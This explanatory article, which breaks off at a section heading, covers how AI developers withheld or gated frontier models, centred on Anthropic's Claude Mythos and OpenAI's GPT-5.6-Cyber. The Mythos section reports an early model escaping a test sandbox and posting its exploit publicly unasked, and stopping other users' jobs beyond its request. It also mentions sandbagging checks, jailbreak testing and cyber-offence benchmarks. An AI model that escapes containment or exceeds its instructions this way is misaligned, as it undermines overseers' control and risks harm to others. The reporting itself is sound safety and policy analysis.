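# Voluntary withholding of frontier AI models by their developers, with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6-Cyber as examples

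## What it means to withhold a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) system that is among the most capable of its time. Developers normally sell access to these models after testing, either through an app or through a programming interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A model is generally available when any ordinary customer can use it in one of these ways. Withholding is a developer's own decision not to make a finished model, or a version of it, generally available.

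In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, withheld models with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber only to users whom it had vetted. Both models therefore had users outside the companies that built them, and "withheld" alone does not describe either case well. Five questions give a fuller description:

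1. What does the developer hold back? It can be a whole model, a single capability that safeguards block for most users, or a permissive version, which the developer has trained or configured to refuse fewer high-risk requests.
2. From whom? Some decisions shut out everyone beyond the company's own staff. Others shut out the public and admit approved customers.
3. Until when, or on what condition? A developer may name a date, name a condition such as better safeguards, or leave the matter open. Outsiders can check a date or a clear condition later.
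4. Who decided? Governments can also keep a model off the market, and a customer may notice no difference, but withholding in the sense used here is the developer's choice.
5. What reason did the developer state? The stated reason may not be the only one. It does give outsiders something to compare with the company's conduct.

### The range of release options

A developer can restrict access to a finished model to varying degrees. At the most restrictive, nobody outside the company can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed test environments, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because meeting its safety standards required more time.

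The next step is gated access, in which people or organisations the developer has approved use a model that runs on machines the developer controls. Claude Mythos Preview is a clear example. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic opened it for defensive security work to eleven named partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations.

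A developer can instead offer a model to everyone and rely on safeguards to limit harmful use. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and checking accounts. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The safeguards are imperfect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set of attempts to get round its refusals on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore made Astra generally available for most purposes but at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers.

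At the open end, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. Meta did this with its LLaMA models.

The difference between hosted and downloadable models matters most when something goes wrong. Requests to a hosted model go to servers run by the developer or its cloud partner, so the developer can read the traffic, tighten a filter, suspend an account or switch the model off for everyone. Researchers call this structured access, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes it as the end of the range where the developer mediates every use. Downloaded weights are a file on somebody else's disk. The developer cannot monitor or disable that file, and the holder can copy it, share it, or retrain the model until it no longer refuses. Commey's economic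 model of release decisions therefore assigns open weights a one-time cost for irreversibility, and it assumes that a skilled attacker can remove any safeguards included in the download. Those safeguards may still deter casual misusers.

Hosted access has its own weaknesses. Outsiders can probe and bypass the safeguards, steal the weights, or train a rival model on the hosted model's answers (distillation). Switching off the model does not disable an attack program that a user has already obtained from it. Honest users also expose their prompts to the provider, and cost or eligibility rules may exclude them. Still, a developer can widen gated access later but cannot withdraw weights it has published, so a cautious company has some reason to start with gated access even when it is unsure how dangerous its model is.

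### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI made the best-known early decision to withhold a model in February 2019, when it declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent prose. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). The company feared misuse, especially the mass production of convincing fake news. In May it began what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions over several months, and it released the full model in November 2019.

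Six months into the process, OpenAI's policy team published a report on the effects of the decision. According to The Decoder, the feared harms never appeared, and other groups' similar models were available by the time of the full release. This says little about whether the delay worked. The public could not use the strongest version for most of the period in which OpenAI watched for misuse, so the absence of harm is consistent with the delay being either useful or needless. The arrival of alternatives somewhat favours the view that it was needless, since a determined propagandist could by then use another group's model.

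Some researchers approved of the caution at the time, while others called it a publicity stunt. Their suspicion was understandable, because saying a product is too powerful to sell also advertises it, and OpenAI was worried about future misuse but had no evidence that GPT-2 could do damage. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, doubted that the staged release was useful because the work was "very easily replicable", but she thought it might set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, hoped it would and presented the staged release as a prototype for responsible norms.

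For several years, few developers followed the precedent set with GPT-2. They settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a programming interface and ChatGPT as a public product. This practice raised the question of how dangerous a model must be before ordinary safeguards no longer suffice, which OpenAI had left to its own judgement at the time of GPT-2.

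### Capability thresholds in the developers' own policies

The leading developers responded by writing their own risk policies, which they can amend. These policies are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger protection.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three categories of ability and sets two levels in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route to such harm.

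| Category | High | What High triggers | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
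| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | The same two requirements, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal deployment | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
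| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a highly capable mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher would have helped in 2024 | Strong security controls | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

The High threshold mainly restricts deployment. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. The Critical threshold also restricts development. In all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

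Neither level obliges OpenAI to keep a model from the public indefinitely, as GPT-6 Astra shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, and declared its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later. The threshold delayed Astra and added protections to it, and OpenAI itself judged whether those protections were good enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company has since outgrown parts of the framework and promises a revision to cover training as well as deployment more fully.

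Anthropic's counterpart, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, works differently. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and its first section makes recommendations for the whole industry. The April 2026 edition shows how thresholds fit into these recommendations, with a table that lists capability thresholds beside the company's planned mitigations. Crossing a threshold calls for heightened protection. Anthropic sets out its own share of the work in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, some with target dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method for defeating the company's own filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as effectively as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported completing the work in October 2026.

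The policy also commits Anthropic to writing Risk Reports, with provisions for publication and outside review. According to Anthropic's changelog, since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

Earlier versions of the policy had stricter triggers, and crossing a higher threshold could lead to very costly mitigations or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, relays two of Anthropic's reasons for the change. If Anthropic paused, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The old rules also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. This second reason is serious, because a company that avoids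 reporting a crossed threshold gives a misleading picture of the risk. Critics still see the change as a retreat. Nathan Calvin, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, charges that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give adequate assurance about risk.

Anthropic can declare that it has met a threshold even when it judges its newest released model to be below it. In November 2026, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told American securities regulators that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had placed that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible,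 but a reader cannot tell from the threshold alone whether a given model may go on sale.

### Why software flaws are the hard case

The ability at issue in the 2026 cases is dual-use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. Defenders must find a flaw in a program before they can repair it, and attackers can use the same search to find the same flaw. The most valuable finds are zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet patched. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why equal access to a capable model does not put the two sides on an equal footing. An attacker has to discover the flaw, write a program that exploits it, and strike. A defender has to discover it, write a patch, test that the patch breaks nothing, release it, and wait for users to install it. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare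 the old and new versions of the software to locate the flaw and attack machines that have not been updated.

Security researchers have long made up for this handicap with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and keeps quiet for a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This works only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. That condition is harder to meet now that many people can use AI models to run the same search at low cost. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish the serious flaws it finds after 30 days, because a second model is increasingly likely to find the same bug.

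Even if secrecy about individual flaws no longer protects defenders for long, a developer can still control who gets the model that finds them. Landolt and colleagues criticize existing risk policies because their thresholds determine whether a company may deploy a model, but not how it should release one that passes the test and is still dangerous if misused. They propose a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders can use the model but the public cannot.

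## How Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 resembled the defender-first window that Landolt and colleagues propose. The main record of how the company came to restrict access is its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the results of its safety tests. This was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available.

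### From training to the announcement

Early training results suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and Anthropic first worried about what the model might do inside the company. Employees use new models for programming, with tools that can let a model run commands without asking permission each time, so a model that behaved badly could damage the company's systems. With earlier models, employees could start this work as soon as a version seemed ready. But Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview away from such work for 24 hours so that a small group could check its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

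The group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. According to Anthropic, these included replaying a week of real coding requests from employees, checking whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and having security specialists try to get it to steal its own weights. The model refused to steal them even under pressure, and the group found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals its developers did not want. Research leaders reviewed the findings and allowed wider internal use, which began on 24 February.

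The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found only through later internal use. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a closed computer environment and send a message to a researcher. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on public websites. Another time, when an employee asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it also stopped similar jobs belonging to all other users. Anthropic later concluded that the 24-hour limit had led testers to look for blatant failures, and that they had not tested the model enough in the long working sessions that concerned them most.

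Anthropic changed the training in response and considers the final version much improved. It still urged outside users not to let the model work where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. These risks did not depend on public release, since Anthropic's employees had already been working with versions of the model for six weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic restricted outside access for a different reason. In its tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The company reasoned that this ability would speed up attacks if anyone could buy the model, so it decided to give access to a small number of partners for defensive work. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that an Anthropic blog post, leaked through human error before the announcement,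 warned of coming models whose ability to exploit flaws would far outpace defenders. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so their head start was somewhat longer than the public dates suggest.

### A decision that the written policy did not require

A reader who knew of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* might assume that Mythos Preview had crossed one of its capability thresholds and that the policy then blocked the release. Anthropic rules this out in a footnote, where it writes that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its risk assessment under that policy, the first under version 3, came to the overall conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment covers four kinds of risk:

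- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, given its safeguards.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** It judged the risk low, with substantial uncertainty, and expected it to stay low even if the model were on general sale.
- **Misaligned behaviour by the model.** It judged the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- **Automated research.** It judged that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, which is the policy's threshold. It held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model.

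This list does not include cyberattacks by outside users, so the assessment had no threshold for the ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model. OpenAI's framework does have a cybersecurity category.

Anthropic could call catastrophic risks low and still consider the model too dangerous to sell to everyone also because its policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A series of attacks on hospitals and banks could do great damage and still fall far short of that. The two positions are harder to reconcile under the definition Anthropic uses for regulatory purposes, which includes any foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage. A large cyberattack could plausibly cause that much financial damage. When Anthropic announced the model, it warned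 that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release at its own discretion, not because the policy required it. The policy did affect the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not be confident that the model fell below the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it applied filters that block such requests in real time.

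Discretion let Anthropic respond to a danger for which it had set no threshold, but it also left outsiders with little to hold the company to. Anthropic could reverse the decision without amending its policy or declaring that a risk had fallen below some level, and nobody could have shown that an earlier or wider release broke a rule. The company's conduct in this case is a better guide to whether it will withhold its next model than the policy's thresholds are.

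### How capable the model was

The case for restricting the model depended on how well it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic measured this with its own tests and gave early versions to outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, also reported results for Mythos Preview.

| Test | Tester | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Anthropic | 35 puzzles from security competitions, ten attempts at each | Solved every puzzle on every attempt |
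| CyberGym | Anthropic | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a general description, one attempt at each | Score of 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic | 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed | Succeeded with four distinct flaws; Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably |
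| Simulated company network | Outside testers whom Anthropic does not name | Complete an attack that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more | First frontier model to complete it |
| Simulated network attack | UK AI Security Institute | Complete an attack of 32 steps, ten attempts, no active defenders | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |

Anthropic's own tests show a clear advance over its earlier models, but each provides only limited evidence about real attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that Cybench had become too easy to be informative. CyberGym uses known flaws, and the model receives a hint about each. In the Firefox test, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, both since patched. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. A success in this test would not have been enough to take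 over an ordinary user's browser, because the testers had switched off the barrier between the browser and the rest of the computer.

More direct evidence comes from software in everyday use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the access programme, reports that the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that allowed an attacker to remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

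The makers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had patched these flaws before Anthropic described them. Anthropic could not publish details of many of the others without helping attackers, so readers at first had to take the company's word. For many of these findings, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. It is practically impossible to construct a different document with the same hash, so when Anthropic releases a report on a flaw, anyone can check that the company already held that report in April. The hash does not show how serious the flaw is.

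The Institute's exercise tested whether the model could carry out an attack from beginning to end. The model completed three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps. A success rate of three in ten is enough against an unmonitored network, where an attacker can try again after a failure. The exercise had no defenders, who can shut an attacker out if they notice the first attempt.

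The unnamed testers similarly concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security. It failed to complete a simulation of the systems that control industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated test environment. The unnamed testers may include the Institute, so the two sets of results may not be independent. Anthropic adds that the model was still improving when it reached the tests' computation limit, so the results are a minimum.

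The evidence that Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws is stronger than the evidence that it can defeat an alert defender. It was still a substantial reason for caution, because a flaw in a common operating system affects even well-defended organisations, and many networks have outdated software and poor monitoring.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Broadcom and Nvidia, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google also competes directly with Anthropic in frontier AI, so Anthropic was evidently willing to let a rival use the model when that rival maintained software that much of the world depends on. Besides the launch partners, Anthropic gave access to other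 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and they could scan open-source programs as well as their own.

The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, not for general programming or research, although it was Anthropic's strongest model in those fields too. Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own code and in finished programs, protect the computers on their networks, and carry out penetration tests, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Ordinary companies could not buy access, but maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

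Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to use the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic monitored its partners' traffic for three kinds of cyber misuse: activities with almost no innocent purpose, such as building a computer worm; risky activities with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and common activities with some potential for harm, such as searching for flaws. It did not block any of these, because blocking would have stopped the defensive work the partners had been given the model to do. During these first months, protection against misuse depended mainly on choosing trustworthy partners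 and noticing if one abused the model. Anthropic said that in later models for the general public it would block the first kind and, in many or most cases, the second.

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It aimed eventually to give all its users models of similar ability ("Mythos-class" models), once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

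On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the roughly 50 already in the programme if they met the company's security requirements. Many of the new organisations supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, which the first group had hardly covered. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic still chose who could join, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* describes the newcomers as organisations it had invited.

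After the expansion, the programme had about 200 members, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. At 150 members per batch, the programme could not have reached most of those defenders in that time. Anthropic therefore had to find a way to sell the model's other abilities widely while holding back the dangerous ones.

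### The split into Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and made Claude Mythos 5 available to Project Glasswing's partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and charged less than half as much for it as for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, but the public could now get most of what it offered by buying Fable 5.

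The two versions differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor the traffic and stop the main model from answering certain requests. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil Claude into a rival model. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic also planned a programme that would remove the biology and chemistry blocks for selected biologists but keep the cybersecurity blocks.

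Anthropic now relied on the safeguards instead of the restriction on customers it had used in April. It reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress in its tests of offensive cyber tasks, although nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. The company also offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic said it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks completely, but aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. To help do this, it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

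Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model sooner, and they flagged some harmless requests from ordinary users. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model. The company said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but the rate could be much higher for a biologist or a security engineer.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it called its safeguards robust enough for one. The final tests may have finished in between, or the company may have accepted safeguards less precise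 than it had hoped for. Anthropic's statement that Fable's safeguards were stricter than would be ideal gives some support to the second explanation. But Anthropic had not published a standard that the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had relaxed its requirements.

The defender-first window lasted 63 days for programming, research and other ordinary work, until the public got a model of this class on 9 June. For finding and exploiting flaws, it continued after that date for as long as Fable's classifiers worked. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the public product as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

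### From invitation to application

Anthropic suspended both models within days, after a US government directive of 12 June, and later restored them. It kept the same division through two further generations. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again described one model with two levels of safeguards, one for everyone and one for approved users only.

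On 6 October, Anthropic opened an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access and moved Project Glasswing's members into the level called Specialized Access. Under Glasswing, Anthropic had mostly sought out organisations whose software mattered to very large numbers of people. Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work, though Anthropic still decides whom to approve. A similar programme exists for the life sciences.

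Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November and listed both versions at the same price. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from early testing, in which Fable 5.2, the public version, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were harmless ones that the older classifiers had stopped by mistake.

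Customers outside the verification programme also gained indirect access to the restricted version. Businesses with an enterprise subscription can use Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has fixed the product's purpose, so these customers do not get open-ended access to the model.

Test results from November suggest that safeguards, rather than the underlying model, now keep the restricted ability from the public. One of Anthropic's benchmarks asks models to rediscover 1,829 flaws that others have published. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends to the public for everyday work, scored 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, higher than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted in September. The company now mainly withholds permission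 to use such abilities, and approved security teams can get that permission for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos.

### The five questions applied to Mythos

The answers to the five questions about withholding changed considerably between April and late November 2026.

| Question | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Mythos 5.2, late November |
|---|---|---|
| What does Anthropic hold back? | The whole model | The permissive version; the public can buy the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 |
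| From whom? | Everyone outside the company except about 50 organisations | Everyone except vetted security teams and life scientists; enterprise customers have indirect use through Claude Security |
| Until when, or on what condition? | No plan to release this model; others of its class to follow once safeguards are strong enough | No date or condition for general availability; organisations can apply for access |
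| Who decided? | Anthropic, at its own discretion | Anthropic, which said in June that it would consult the US government on widening access |
| What reason did it state? | Misuse for cyberattacks | Misuse for cyberattacks or dangerous biological work |

The condition Anthropic set in April is the weakest of these answers. Anthropic named a goal, safeguards that could reliably block dangerous outputs, but gave no date or measure of success. It could therefore declare the condition met whenever it judged the safeguards ready, and it did so in June. A published target, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards under expert attack, would have let others check that judgement.

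Anthropic's conduct fits the reason it gave. It feared attacks on software, and it gave the model first to organisations that maintain software. When it opened the model to the public, it blocked the cybersecurity abilities and accepted that this would annoy some paying customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still gives the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons as the reason for sending many queries on these subjects to weaker models. The same conduct would also suit a company with commercial motives, since from June Anthropic could charge the public for nearly everything else the model could do.

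## How OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to be better at finding zero-day vulnerabilities and building exploits, and to refuse fewer of the dual-use requests that security specialists make. Sol was already generally available after a limited preview in June, so OpenAI restricted only the new version, which it offered to users it had vetted.

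OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and changes to Daybreak, the programme that controls access to it. OpenAI launched the model without a system card and promised one later, so outsiders had less to examine at launch than they had with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

### Three permissive versions in four months

Defenders want permissive versions because ordinary safeguards can block legitimate security work. A tester authorized to attack a company's network may send the same request as a criminal, and a cautious model refuses both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had encountered high refusal rates across frontier models.

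OpenAI's first response was Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that began in February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity got fewer refusals, and a few organisations could work with more permissive models. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and that its highest tiers would get a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview a week earlier. In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2026) interprets the new model as a response to Mythos. The timing suggests he may be right about the announcement, but OpenAI had already been giving selected defenders special access for two months.

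| Version | Announced | What OpenAI changed | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Fewer refusals; can analyse compiled software without its source code | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Fewer refusals, with no large gain in ability intended | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | Far fewer refusals; extra training in finding and exploiting flaws | Approved users in Daybreak's upper tier |

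OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differed in May. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. The same model wrote the exploit for a user with Trusted Access, but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live attack and tested it on a practice service.

OpenAI's vetting became stricter over the same months. In April, according to Willison, an individual could get access by submitting a photo of a government identity document, which Persona processed. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, while organisations could instead attest that their sign-in systems did so. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, both open to individuals and organisations: Daybreak Blue for most defensive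 work and Daybreak Red for the specialised models. By late November, OpenAI no longer accepted individual applications for Red, although a few people had access as exceptions.

In April, OpenAI said it did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it would rely on clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate. Its November rules depart from those principles by including a much less objective criterion, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A well-known security company can show this more easily than an unknown researcher.

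### What the completion test measures

OpenAI built an internal test to show how much less often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests for advanced security work. The requests include bypassing a login check, combining several flaws into one attack, and privilege escalation, in which an intruder with limited rights on a machine gains fuller control of it. The score is the share of requests the model completes.

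| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

OpenAI restricts Sol in two layers. Filters outside the model screen requests, and the model's training leads it to refuse some of those that get through. Daybreak Blue removes the filters, but Sol still refused 98% of the test requests, which is why the first two rows differ so little. Removing the filters was therefore not enough for this kind of work, and OpenAI had to train a separate version. Anthropic instead used the same model for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different classifiers for each.

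The test mostly measures a model's willingness to answer requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on Sol, and Sol does as well or better on some tests of security skill, so a difference in ability cannot explain the jump from 2% to 95%. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* also describes the main change as compliance rather than intelligence. OpenAI defines the score as how often a model responds to a request, so a high score does not show that the resulting code works. OpenAI wrote the test and published only a few sample requests.

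One of those samples asks for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Cookies can keep a user logged in to websites, so a thief with them may be able to enter the user's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Sol refused with and without its filters, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber. A hired tester could have a good reason to request this program, but in May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block for Trusted Access users. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI relied much more on vetting users.

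### How much more the model can do

ExploitGym is a better guide to ability than the completion test. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created the benchmark with OpenAI and other frontier developers. In each task, a model receives a known flaw and must produce a working exploit that lets an attacker run code of their choice. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on it than both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives its score as 32.1%. The model therefore failed at about two-thirds of these exploits, although it agreed to nearly everything in the completion test, which uses different tasks.

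Even ExploitGym may not completely separate ability from willingness, because a model that refuses a task scores nothing on it. OpenAI saw an extreme case in November on another benchmark, RemoteExploitBench, when GPT-6 Astra refused every task under Daybreak Blue. Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead over Sol could also be due to Sol refusing tasks.

OpenAI's other tests gave mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol, the general model, at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. It did worse on a test that also gives points for the quality of the written report, and OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. On ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test that leaves more of the target's defences in place, Sol performed best within the standard limit of 300 steps, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

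The model has also found flaws in software that people use every day. OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could combine them to escape one of V8's protective barriers. Google has issued a fix. OpenAI also reported three critical flaws in a popular database and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system, without naming the products. These finds show that the model is useful, but not how much the additional training contributed, because OpenAI did not report what Sol would have found with the same time and effort.

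### How users get through the gate

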